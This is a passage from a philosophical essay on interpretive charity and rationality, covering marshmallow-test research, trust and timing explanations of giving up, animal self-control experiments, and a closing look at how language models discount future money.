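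Armstrong and Mindermann treat the opposite reading of Mara as a possibility that we need an extra assumption to exclude. A follower of Davidson would say it isn't a real possibility, because a desire normally leads someone towards what she wants, so a state that always led Mara away from poverty wouldn't be a desire for poverty. W. V. Quine, from whom Davidson took the idea of charity, thought something similar about meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine held that nothing settles what a speaker means because there is no further fact to find, not because we lack evidence.

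Davidson's answer is convincing about the opposite reading, but it doesn't settle how to interpret the original $100 choice. Mara could be impatient, doubtful or discounting hyperbolically, and in each case she would be rational enough to interpret.

### How much rationality, and of what kind

Charity can't require us to assume that people are perfectly rational, because they often make mistakes. In a well-known experiment, people see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an odd number on the other side. The answer is E and 4, but many choose E and 5.

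Some psychologists conclude from such experiments that people are irrational. Ludwig replies that we can identify the mistake only because we assume that these people understood the instructions, wanted to solve the puzzle and could recognize vowels. They may have understood the rule to mean that *only* cards with vowels have odd numbers, in which case turning over the 5 makes sense. Most of them see their mistake when someone explains it.

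Christopher Cherniak and Stephen Stich suggest that there are no particular inferences that every thinker must be able to make. They think we can imagine people who find our hardest inferences easy and our easiest ones hard. Ludwig doubts this, because someone who couldn't see that "it is raining and cold" implies "it is raining" wouldn't have our concept of "and", so we couldn't credit her with harder inferences that use it. That seems right for the simplest inferences, but an agent could still get many others wrong. Ludwig accepts that there is no exact point at which someone becomes too incoherent to count as an agent.

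The minimum of rationality might be coherence or responding to reasons. Müller examines this question in *Minimal Rationality* through the work of the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who held that every attitude must be rational under at least one true description. De Sousa's official view was that rationality only forbids incoherence. But he also judged attitudes by whether they fit their objects, and thought that we can make sense of someone's fear of a dog only if something about the dog, such as its growling, strikes her as dangerous. Müller argues that this suggests the minimum is responding to reasons instead.

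If we assume only that Mara is coherent, we can reject the opposite reading, because on that reading she knowingly chooses the wrong means to her ends every time. But this assumption doesn't exclude the circular reading. If all she wants is to do exactly what she does, she is perfectly coherent and always succeeds. To reject that reading, we have to assume that she wants the sorts of things people have some reason to want, as Lewis's version of charity allows.

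This assumption has to be loose. Velleman's disaffected and punkish characters want things without seeing any good in them, and we understand them well enough. It is more plausible to require that most of a person's wants, rather than all of them, respond to something worth wanting. Quinn's man, who turns on radios for no reason, is intelligible partly because we suppose he also eats when hungry and gets out of the rain.

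### Whether charity hides irrationality

If interpreters must make people look rational, they may overlook real irrationality. A charitable observer could always say that a smoker lights up because she prefers smoking to health, and if every choice were explained this way, nobody would ever count as acting against their own judgement.

Aronowitz's *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* gives a more precise version of this worry. In its example, you slightly prefer aubergine to Xi'an noodles. Then you notice that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which you like less than the Xi'an noodles, and you choose the Xi'an noodles. Adding a dish you don't choose seems to have reversed your preference between the other two.

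Psychologists can explain this with a model in which you estimate your own tastes from only a few samples. Seeing that one dish is clearly better than another is then some evidence that it is good. But the model can be interpreted in two ways.

| | Your preferences are the tastes you sample from | Your preferences are your tendencies to sample |
|---|---|---|
| Are your preferences stable and consistent? | Yes | No |
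| Do your choices always reflect your preferences? | No | Yes |

Both interpretations predict the same choices, so no further menu could show which is correct. Brain scans might not help either, because decision theory doesn't specify what a preference would look like in the brain. Simplicity favours one interpretation for people who are almost perfectly consistent and the other for people who are very erratic, but most of us are somewhere in between. Aronowitz adds that it would be unfair to choose whichever interpretation makes a person seem more rational. Doing so would bias psychologists' research into how rational people are.

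The usual reply is that charity applies to a person's attitudes as a whole, not to each choice separately. Davidson called irrationality a "perturbation of reason", meaning that we can recognize it only as a departure from a mostly rational pattern. Suppose the smoker throws away her cigarettes on Sunday night, buys nicotine patches, asks her friends not to give her any cigarettes, and on Monday borrows one from a stranger. If we say that she simply prefers smoking, we can explain why she borrowed the cigarette, but not why she bought the patches or asked her friends for help. The most charitable reading of her behaviour as a whole is that she wants to stop and sometimes acts irrationally, against her own judgement.

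That is a good reply about lapses like hers, but it doesn't answer Aronowitz, whose two interpretations both cover everything you do and differ only in where they place the fault. Another problem is that if we can't interpret people without finding them mostly rational, then psychologists didn't discover that people are mostly rational, and no experiment could refute it. Experiments can still show which mistakes people make and how often.

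The reply also works only if the smoker's behaviour shows a pattern. If she had never tried to stop, never hidden her cigarettes and never complained about them, a charitable observer would have no reason to think she wanted anything other than to smoke.

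## Experiments on waiting, and what they show about the chooser

In the late 1960s the psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues began offering treats to children at Stanford University's Bing Nursery School. In the best-known version of their experiment, a child could eat one marshmallow straight away or get two by waiting for the experimenter to come back. Many children started to wait but ate the marshmallow after a few minutes, much as a smoker might break a resolution halfway through an evening.

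A child who likes two marshmallows better than one might stop waiting because she is weak-willed, but there are other possible reasons, and what would help her wait longer depends on the reason.

| Why she stops waiting | What should help |
|---|---|
| She can't resist a treat in front of her | Something to take her mind off it |
| She doubts that the second marshmallow will come | Evidence that the experimenter keeps promises |
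| She thinks the wait may be very long | Some sign of how much time is left |
| She cares little about anything that isn't immediate | A much larger reward |

Only the first explanation is clearly a failure to do what she herself thinks best. Doubting the promise or the length of the wait can be sensible, and whether caring little about the future is a fault depends on the arguments about pure time preference. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing one condition and seeing whether that changes how long people wait.

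### Mischel's children and their later lives

*Rational snacking* (Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin, 2013) reports that in an experiment Mischel and a colleague published in 1970, 75 per cent of the children gave in, after an average of 5.7 minutes. Mischel's team also found that children waited longer if an adult suggested fun things to think about. This counts against the idea that the early eaters simply didn't want a second marshmallow very much, because the fun thoughts didn't make it bigger or bring it sooner. It doesn't quite prove that they lacked self-control, though, because waiting alone is boring, and having something fun to think about makes waiting less of a sacrifice.

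The experiment became famous because the children who had waited longer later tended to get higher scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, and were less likely to abuse drugs. According to *Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification*, waiting predicted self-regulation in the teenage years especially well for children who had faced the hardest version, with the treats in view and no advice on how to cope. Mischel and his colleagues took the wait as an early sign of a lasting personal quality.

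These children all came from one university nursery, and researchers studying a more varied group found weaker links. Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, used data from a study that had recruited 1,364 American babies at ten sites and later gave many of them a seven-minute version of the test at age four. They focused on children whose mothers had not finished college, and found that each extra minute of waiting predicted a gain of about a tenth of a standard deviation in achievement at fifteen, half the size of the original link. The gain shrank by two thirds when they allowed for family background, the home environment and the child's early cognitive ability. Most of the difference in achievement lay between children who could wait at least 20 seconds and children who couldn't. A 20-second wait is evidence that a child can stop herself from reaching out,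 but little evidence of how she weighs the present against the future.

In *Same Data Set, Different Conclusions*, Michaelson and Munakata (2020) analysed the same data, following a plan they had registered before that work came out. They compared the 55 per cent of children who had waited the full seven minutes with the rest. In the table, a positive number means the children who waited scored higher at fifteen. The last column adjusts for how each child was already doing at four.

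| Outcome at fifteen | Link with waiting | Link after allowing for the same outcome at four |
|---|---|---|
| Academic achievement | 0.27 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Social skills | 0.18 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Problem behaviour | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| Personality | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Emotion regulation | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.10 (not significant) |

Only the link with problem behaviour remained. Watts and colleagues had found no such link, perhaps because they measured behaviour with only part of a standard questionnaire, while Michaelson and Munakata used all of it.

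Michaelson and Munakata then asked what might explain the link. Whether a child had waited accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in problem behaviour, compared with 17 per cent for waiting and self-control together and 30 per cent for waiting and social support together. They suggest that the test predicts later behaviour because it reflects a child's surroundings. That may be right, but they measured social support from ages four to fifteen, over the same years as the behaviour, so some of these children may have lost support because they behaved badly.

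Mischel helped plan a study of the Bing children in midlife. UCLA Anderson Review's *New Study Disavows Marshmallow Test's Predictive Powers* describes an index of 86 survey answers about the participants' self-regulation. Their parents answered when the participants were about 17, and the participants answered for themselves at about 27 and 37. The index moderately predicted many outcomes, and adding the marshmallow results barely improved the predictions.

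Even a strong link between waiting and exam results ten years later would not have shown that it was rational to wait. A child who prefers one marshmallow now has not made a mistake just because patient children do better on average. To judge her choice, we need to know what she believed about the second marshmallow.

### Broken promises

Kidd and colleagues set out to change that belief. They invited 28 children, aged from three and a half to nearly six, to do an art project. A researcher showed each child a jar of old crayons and said the child could use them now or wait for a new set of art supplies. The jar was hard to open, so every child waited. Two and a half minutes later, the researcher brought half the children a tray of exciting supplies, but told the other half that she had made a mistake and there weren't any. She then did the same with one small sticker and a promise of better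 ones.

The marshmallow came next, with a limit of 15 minutes.

| What the child had seen | Average wait | Children who waited the full 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Two kept promises | 12 min 2 s | 9 of 14 |
| Two broken promises | 3 min 2 s | 1 of 14 |

The researchers assigned the children to groups at random, so it is unlikely that one group had far more self-control by chance. They also checked whether broken promises had put children in a bad mood, but the groups didn't differ systematically in how much they smiled or fidgeted or how contented they looked. The results are therefore strong evidence that the wait doesn't measure self-control alone. A child in a crowded shelter, where bigger children take her things and adults forget their promises, may be wise to eat the marshmallow at once.

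Self-control could still matter. Five children gave in although the researcher had kept both promises, and Kidd and colleagues don't claim that trust explains everything. *Delaying gratification depends on social trust* also points out a flaw in their design. The children who saw broken promises ended up with worse crayons and stickers, and rewards can themselves affect self-control. The experiments in that later paper avoided this problem by varying only how trustworthy a stranger seemed, using short descriptions and pictures of faces. People were less willing to wait for a reward from a stranger they trusted less.

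*Varieties of trust* offers another check, with children.

*Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* measured how long three- and four-year-olds would wait, up to a limit of 900 seconds. Children in the baseline group waited 734 seconds on average. Those who had seen an adult fail to keep commitments waited an average of 535 seconds if the outcome was bad for them and 394 seconds if it was good. Disappointment alone would not explain these results, because the children who had a good outcome gave up 340 seconds sooner than the baseline group.

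Promises can also help children wait longer. In an online study, *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*, five- and six-year-olds had to rely on a partner who was also waiting. They waited longer when the partner promised to wait than when the partner sounded unsure.

### When giving up is the best policy

A child may trust the experimenter completely and still not know how long she will be away. McGuire and Kable (2013) argue in *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* that it can then be rational to wait for a while and give up, even for someone whose preferences never change.

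Suppose a second marshmallow is worth 10 points to Lily and each minute of waiting takes away 1 point. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the experimenter will be back in exactly two minutes, and a 30 per cent chance that something has gone wrong and the experimenter will be away for an hour. Noah has the same tastes, but he thinks the experimenter is equally likely to return at any moment in the next 15 minutes.

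| Policy | Expected gain for Lily | Expected gain for Noah |
|---|---|---|
| Eat at once | 0 | 0 |
| Wait two minutes, then eat | 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 | −0.5 |
| Wait until the experimenter returns | 10 − 19.4 = −9.4 | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 |

Lily should wait two minutes and then eat. At the start she expects to wait 19.4 minutes on average, but if nobody comes within two minutes, she knows she has another 58 to go. Noah's expected wait gets shorter as time passes. After ten minutes he expects only two and a half more, so he should never start waiting and then give up.

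Lily is time consistent, because she followed the plan she would have chosen at the beginning. To an observer she seems to have changed her mind, since she turned down the marshmallow at first and ate it two minutes later, although it was no more tempting than before. But by then she had learned that the experimenter wasn't coming back soon, whereas Ellen, the hyperbolic discounter, switched to the smaller sum without learning anything new.

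Sozou argues that the passing of time is good news, because a promise that has lasted is probably safe. However, when it is uncertain how long a reward will take, a long wait so far can be a sign of a longer wait to come.

People do seem to think like this. McGuire and Kable asked people to predict how much longer various delays would last, and in several everyday settings they predicted a longer remaining wait when more time had already passed. In an earlier study, *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience*, McGuire and Kable (2012) found that people adjusted how long they persisted based on the delays they had experienced.

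Their model can also account for differences between children in the marshmallow test, but that doesn't show that the children were thinking about how long the experimenter would be gone. A direct test would be to give some of them a clear sign of the time left, such as a sand timer, and see whether they waited longer. In the large American study, the experimenter told the children that she would be gone for seven minutes, but few four-year-olds know how long that is, so they may still have been uncertain about the wait.

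This defence won't excuse most smokers who try to quit and then go back to smoking. Suppose a woman stops smoking because a friend says that the cravings will fade in a fortnight. If she still has them after two months, she can reasonably expect them to last a good while longer. But Lily gets nothing for waiting unless the experimenter returns, whereas the smoker has probably gained something from every week without cigarettes.

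### Apes and monkeys

Researchers have given similar choices to many other animals, including crows and parrots. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* defines delay of gratification as waiting, making more effort now, or both, to get something more valuable later. According to *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots*, delaying gratification is harder than stopping an impulsive movement, because the animal also has to decide whether the later reward is worth the wait.

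Chimpanzees and bonobos behave as if they were weighing the delay. In an experiment from *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes*, they chose between a small reward now and a larger one after one or two minutes. The table gives the share of trials in which they chose to wait.

| | One-minute delay | Two-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 63.9% | 54.5% |
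| Bonobos | 55.3% | 47.3% |

All the apes had first passed a test in which they had to pick the larger of two amounts, so those that took the small reward could tell it was smaller. They also took the delay into account, since both species waited less often when it was longer. But a figure near 50 per cent could mean either that each ape waited about half the time or that some apes nearly always waited and others hardly ever did. The gap between the species could easily come from an inherited difference in temperament.

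Monkeys look very impatient in the standard experiments, often treating a reward as worth half as much if it comes a few seconds later. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, suspected that the experiments made them look that way. They gave four rhesus monkeys the standard choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. Mixed in with these trials was a computer game that imitated foraging, in which the monkeys decided when to leave one patch of food for another. The same monkeys were much more patient in the game. Their discount rates from the standard task predicted their foraging poorly, while equations for optimal foraging predicted it well. A monkey that was unusually patient at one task on a given day was no more likely to be patient at the other.

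One reason animals choose a smaller, sooner reward may be the pause that experimenters add after each reward. Without it, an animal could get more food by always taking the quick option and moving on to the next trial. *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting* (Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden, 2013) examines how this pause distorts the results. Suppose a monkey can have two drops of juice after 2 seconds or four drops after 8, and every trial lasts 10 seconds. Always choosing four drops would give it twice as much juice per minute. But if the monkey doesn't take the pause into account, two drops in 2 seconds will seem a better rate than four drops in 8. It would then choose the smaller reward because it misjudged the timing, even though it wanted as much juice as it could get.

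The monkeys' choices therefore don't reveal a level of impatience that stays the same across tasks. This is also a reason to be cautious about calling a child impatient after a single marshmallow test.

### Does waiting show an openness to reasons?

*Waiting for a better possibility*, a study of birds in the crow family, links self-control with intelligence in chimpanzees as well as in humans. This could be because animals that wait are thinking about what they will gain, or because clever animals are better at learning a habit of holding back.

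Alex Kacelnik, a biologist who studies animal decisions, pointed out that people mean different things when they call an animal rational. Philosophers and psychologists usually mean that it reached its beliefs or choices by reasoning. Economists mean that its choices are consistent, as if it were maximizing something, and biologists mean that its behaviour helps it to pass on its genes. A tree that drops its leaves in a drought may be rational in the biologist's sense. The experiments don't show whether the foraging monkeys reasoned. The monkeys probably do well by the biologist's standard, because they collect food efficiently. Unless they misunderstood the pause, they do worse by the economist's standard, because no single discount rate fits both of their tasks.

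The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that an animal could act for reasons without being able to reflect on them or put them into words. The important thing, on her view, is flexibility, meaning that the animal can use different means to reach the same end, and the same means to reach different ends, as its circumstances change. She also allowed that an animal might have this flexibility in some situations and not in others.

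By Hurley's standard, how long an animal waits matters less than what would make it stop. The apes waited less often for a more distant reward, which is some evidence that they meet the standard, but they could have learned this over many trials. The evidence would be stronger if an ape stopped waiting the first time it saw someone carry the food away, or if it found its own way to hide the tempting reward from view.

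The children did something closer to this, because they applied to marshmallows what they had seen with crayons and stickers. But they may not have reasoned that the researcher was unreliable. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* discusses a similar doubt about another experiment, in which three- and four-year-olds watched one adult name familiar objects correctly and another call a shoe a ball. Many of the children then refused to accept the second adult's name for an object they had never seen. They may have treated her mistakes as a reason not to believe her, or merely have come to associate her with things being wrong. In the same way, a child may eat the marshmallow because she associates the researcher with being let down and feels uneasy.

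The experiment with good outcomes makes the simplest version of that story less likely, because those children had less to feel let down about. The work on strangers makes it less likely still, at least for its participants, who had never met the strangers and had no broken promises to remember. They responded to what they read or saw, and the descriptions seem to have given them a reason to doubt that the reward would come. A face is much poorer evidence of honesty, so the people who relied on one were perhaps responding to reasons badly, but people can be criticized for that in a way they can't be for being hungry.

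In these experiments, the preference that responds to reasons is the one for one marshmallow now over the prospect of two later. The children who saw broken promises presumably still liked two marshmallows better than one. If the researcher had shown them the second marshmallow and locked it in a box that would open by itself, many might have waited. So the evidence suggests that even young children have some reason-apt preferences, but it doesn't show that their liking for marshmallows is one of them. And since waiting can be just a habit, the evidence gives only modest support to treating temporal flexibility as a sign of being open to reasons.

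### Language models and money

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) put choices of this kind to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They repeatedly asked each model to choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of one month to five years. From the answers, they worked out which later sum the model treated as equal to $1,000 now. If that sum was $1,500 for a one-year delay, for example, the weight for that delay was 1,000/1,500, or 0.67. The weights for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. The hyperbolic curve fitted better as the models got larger.

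The result may not apply to every model, because Mazeika and colleagues left out of their main analysis any model whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, and newer models may answer differently. No model had to wait or stood to receive any money. Because the models learned from human writing, their answers may only repeat how people talk about money. The questions compared different delays from a single starting point, so they can't show whether a model would reverse its choice once the earlier payment was due.

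The hyperbolic shape alone doesn't show that these models give considerable weight to the future, though Mazeika and colleagues also infer this from it. Someone who discounts hyperbolically with a weight of 1/(1 + t) after t months gives a payment in five years less than 2 per cent of the weight of a payment today, compared with about 55 per cent for someone who discounts exponentially by 1 per cent a month.
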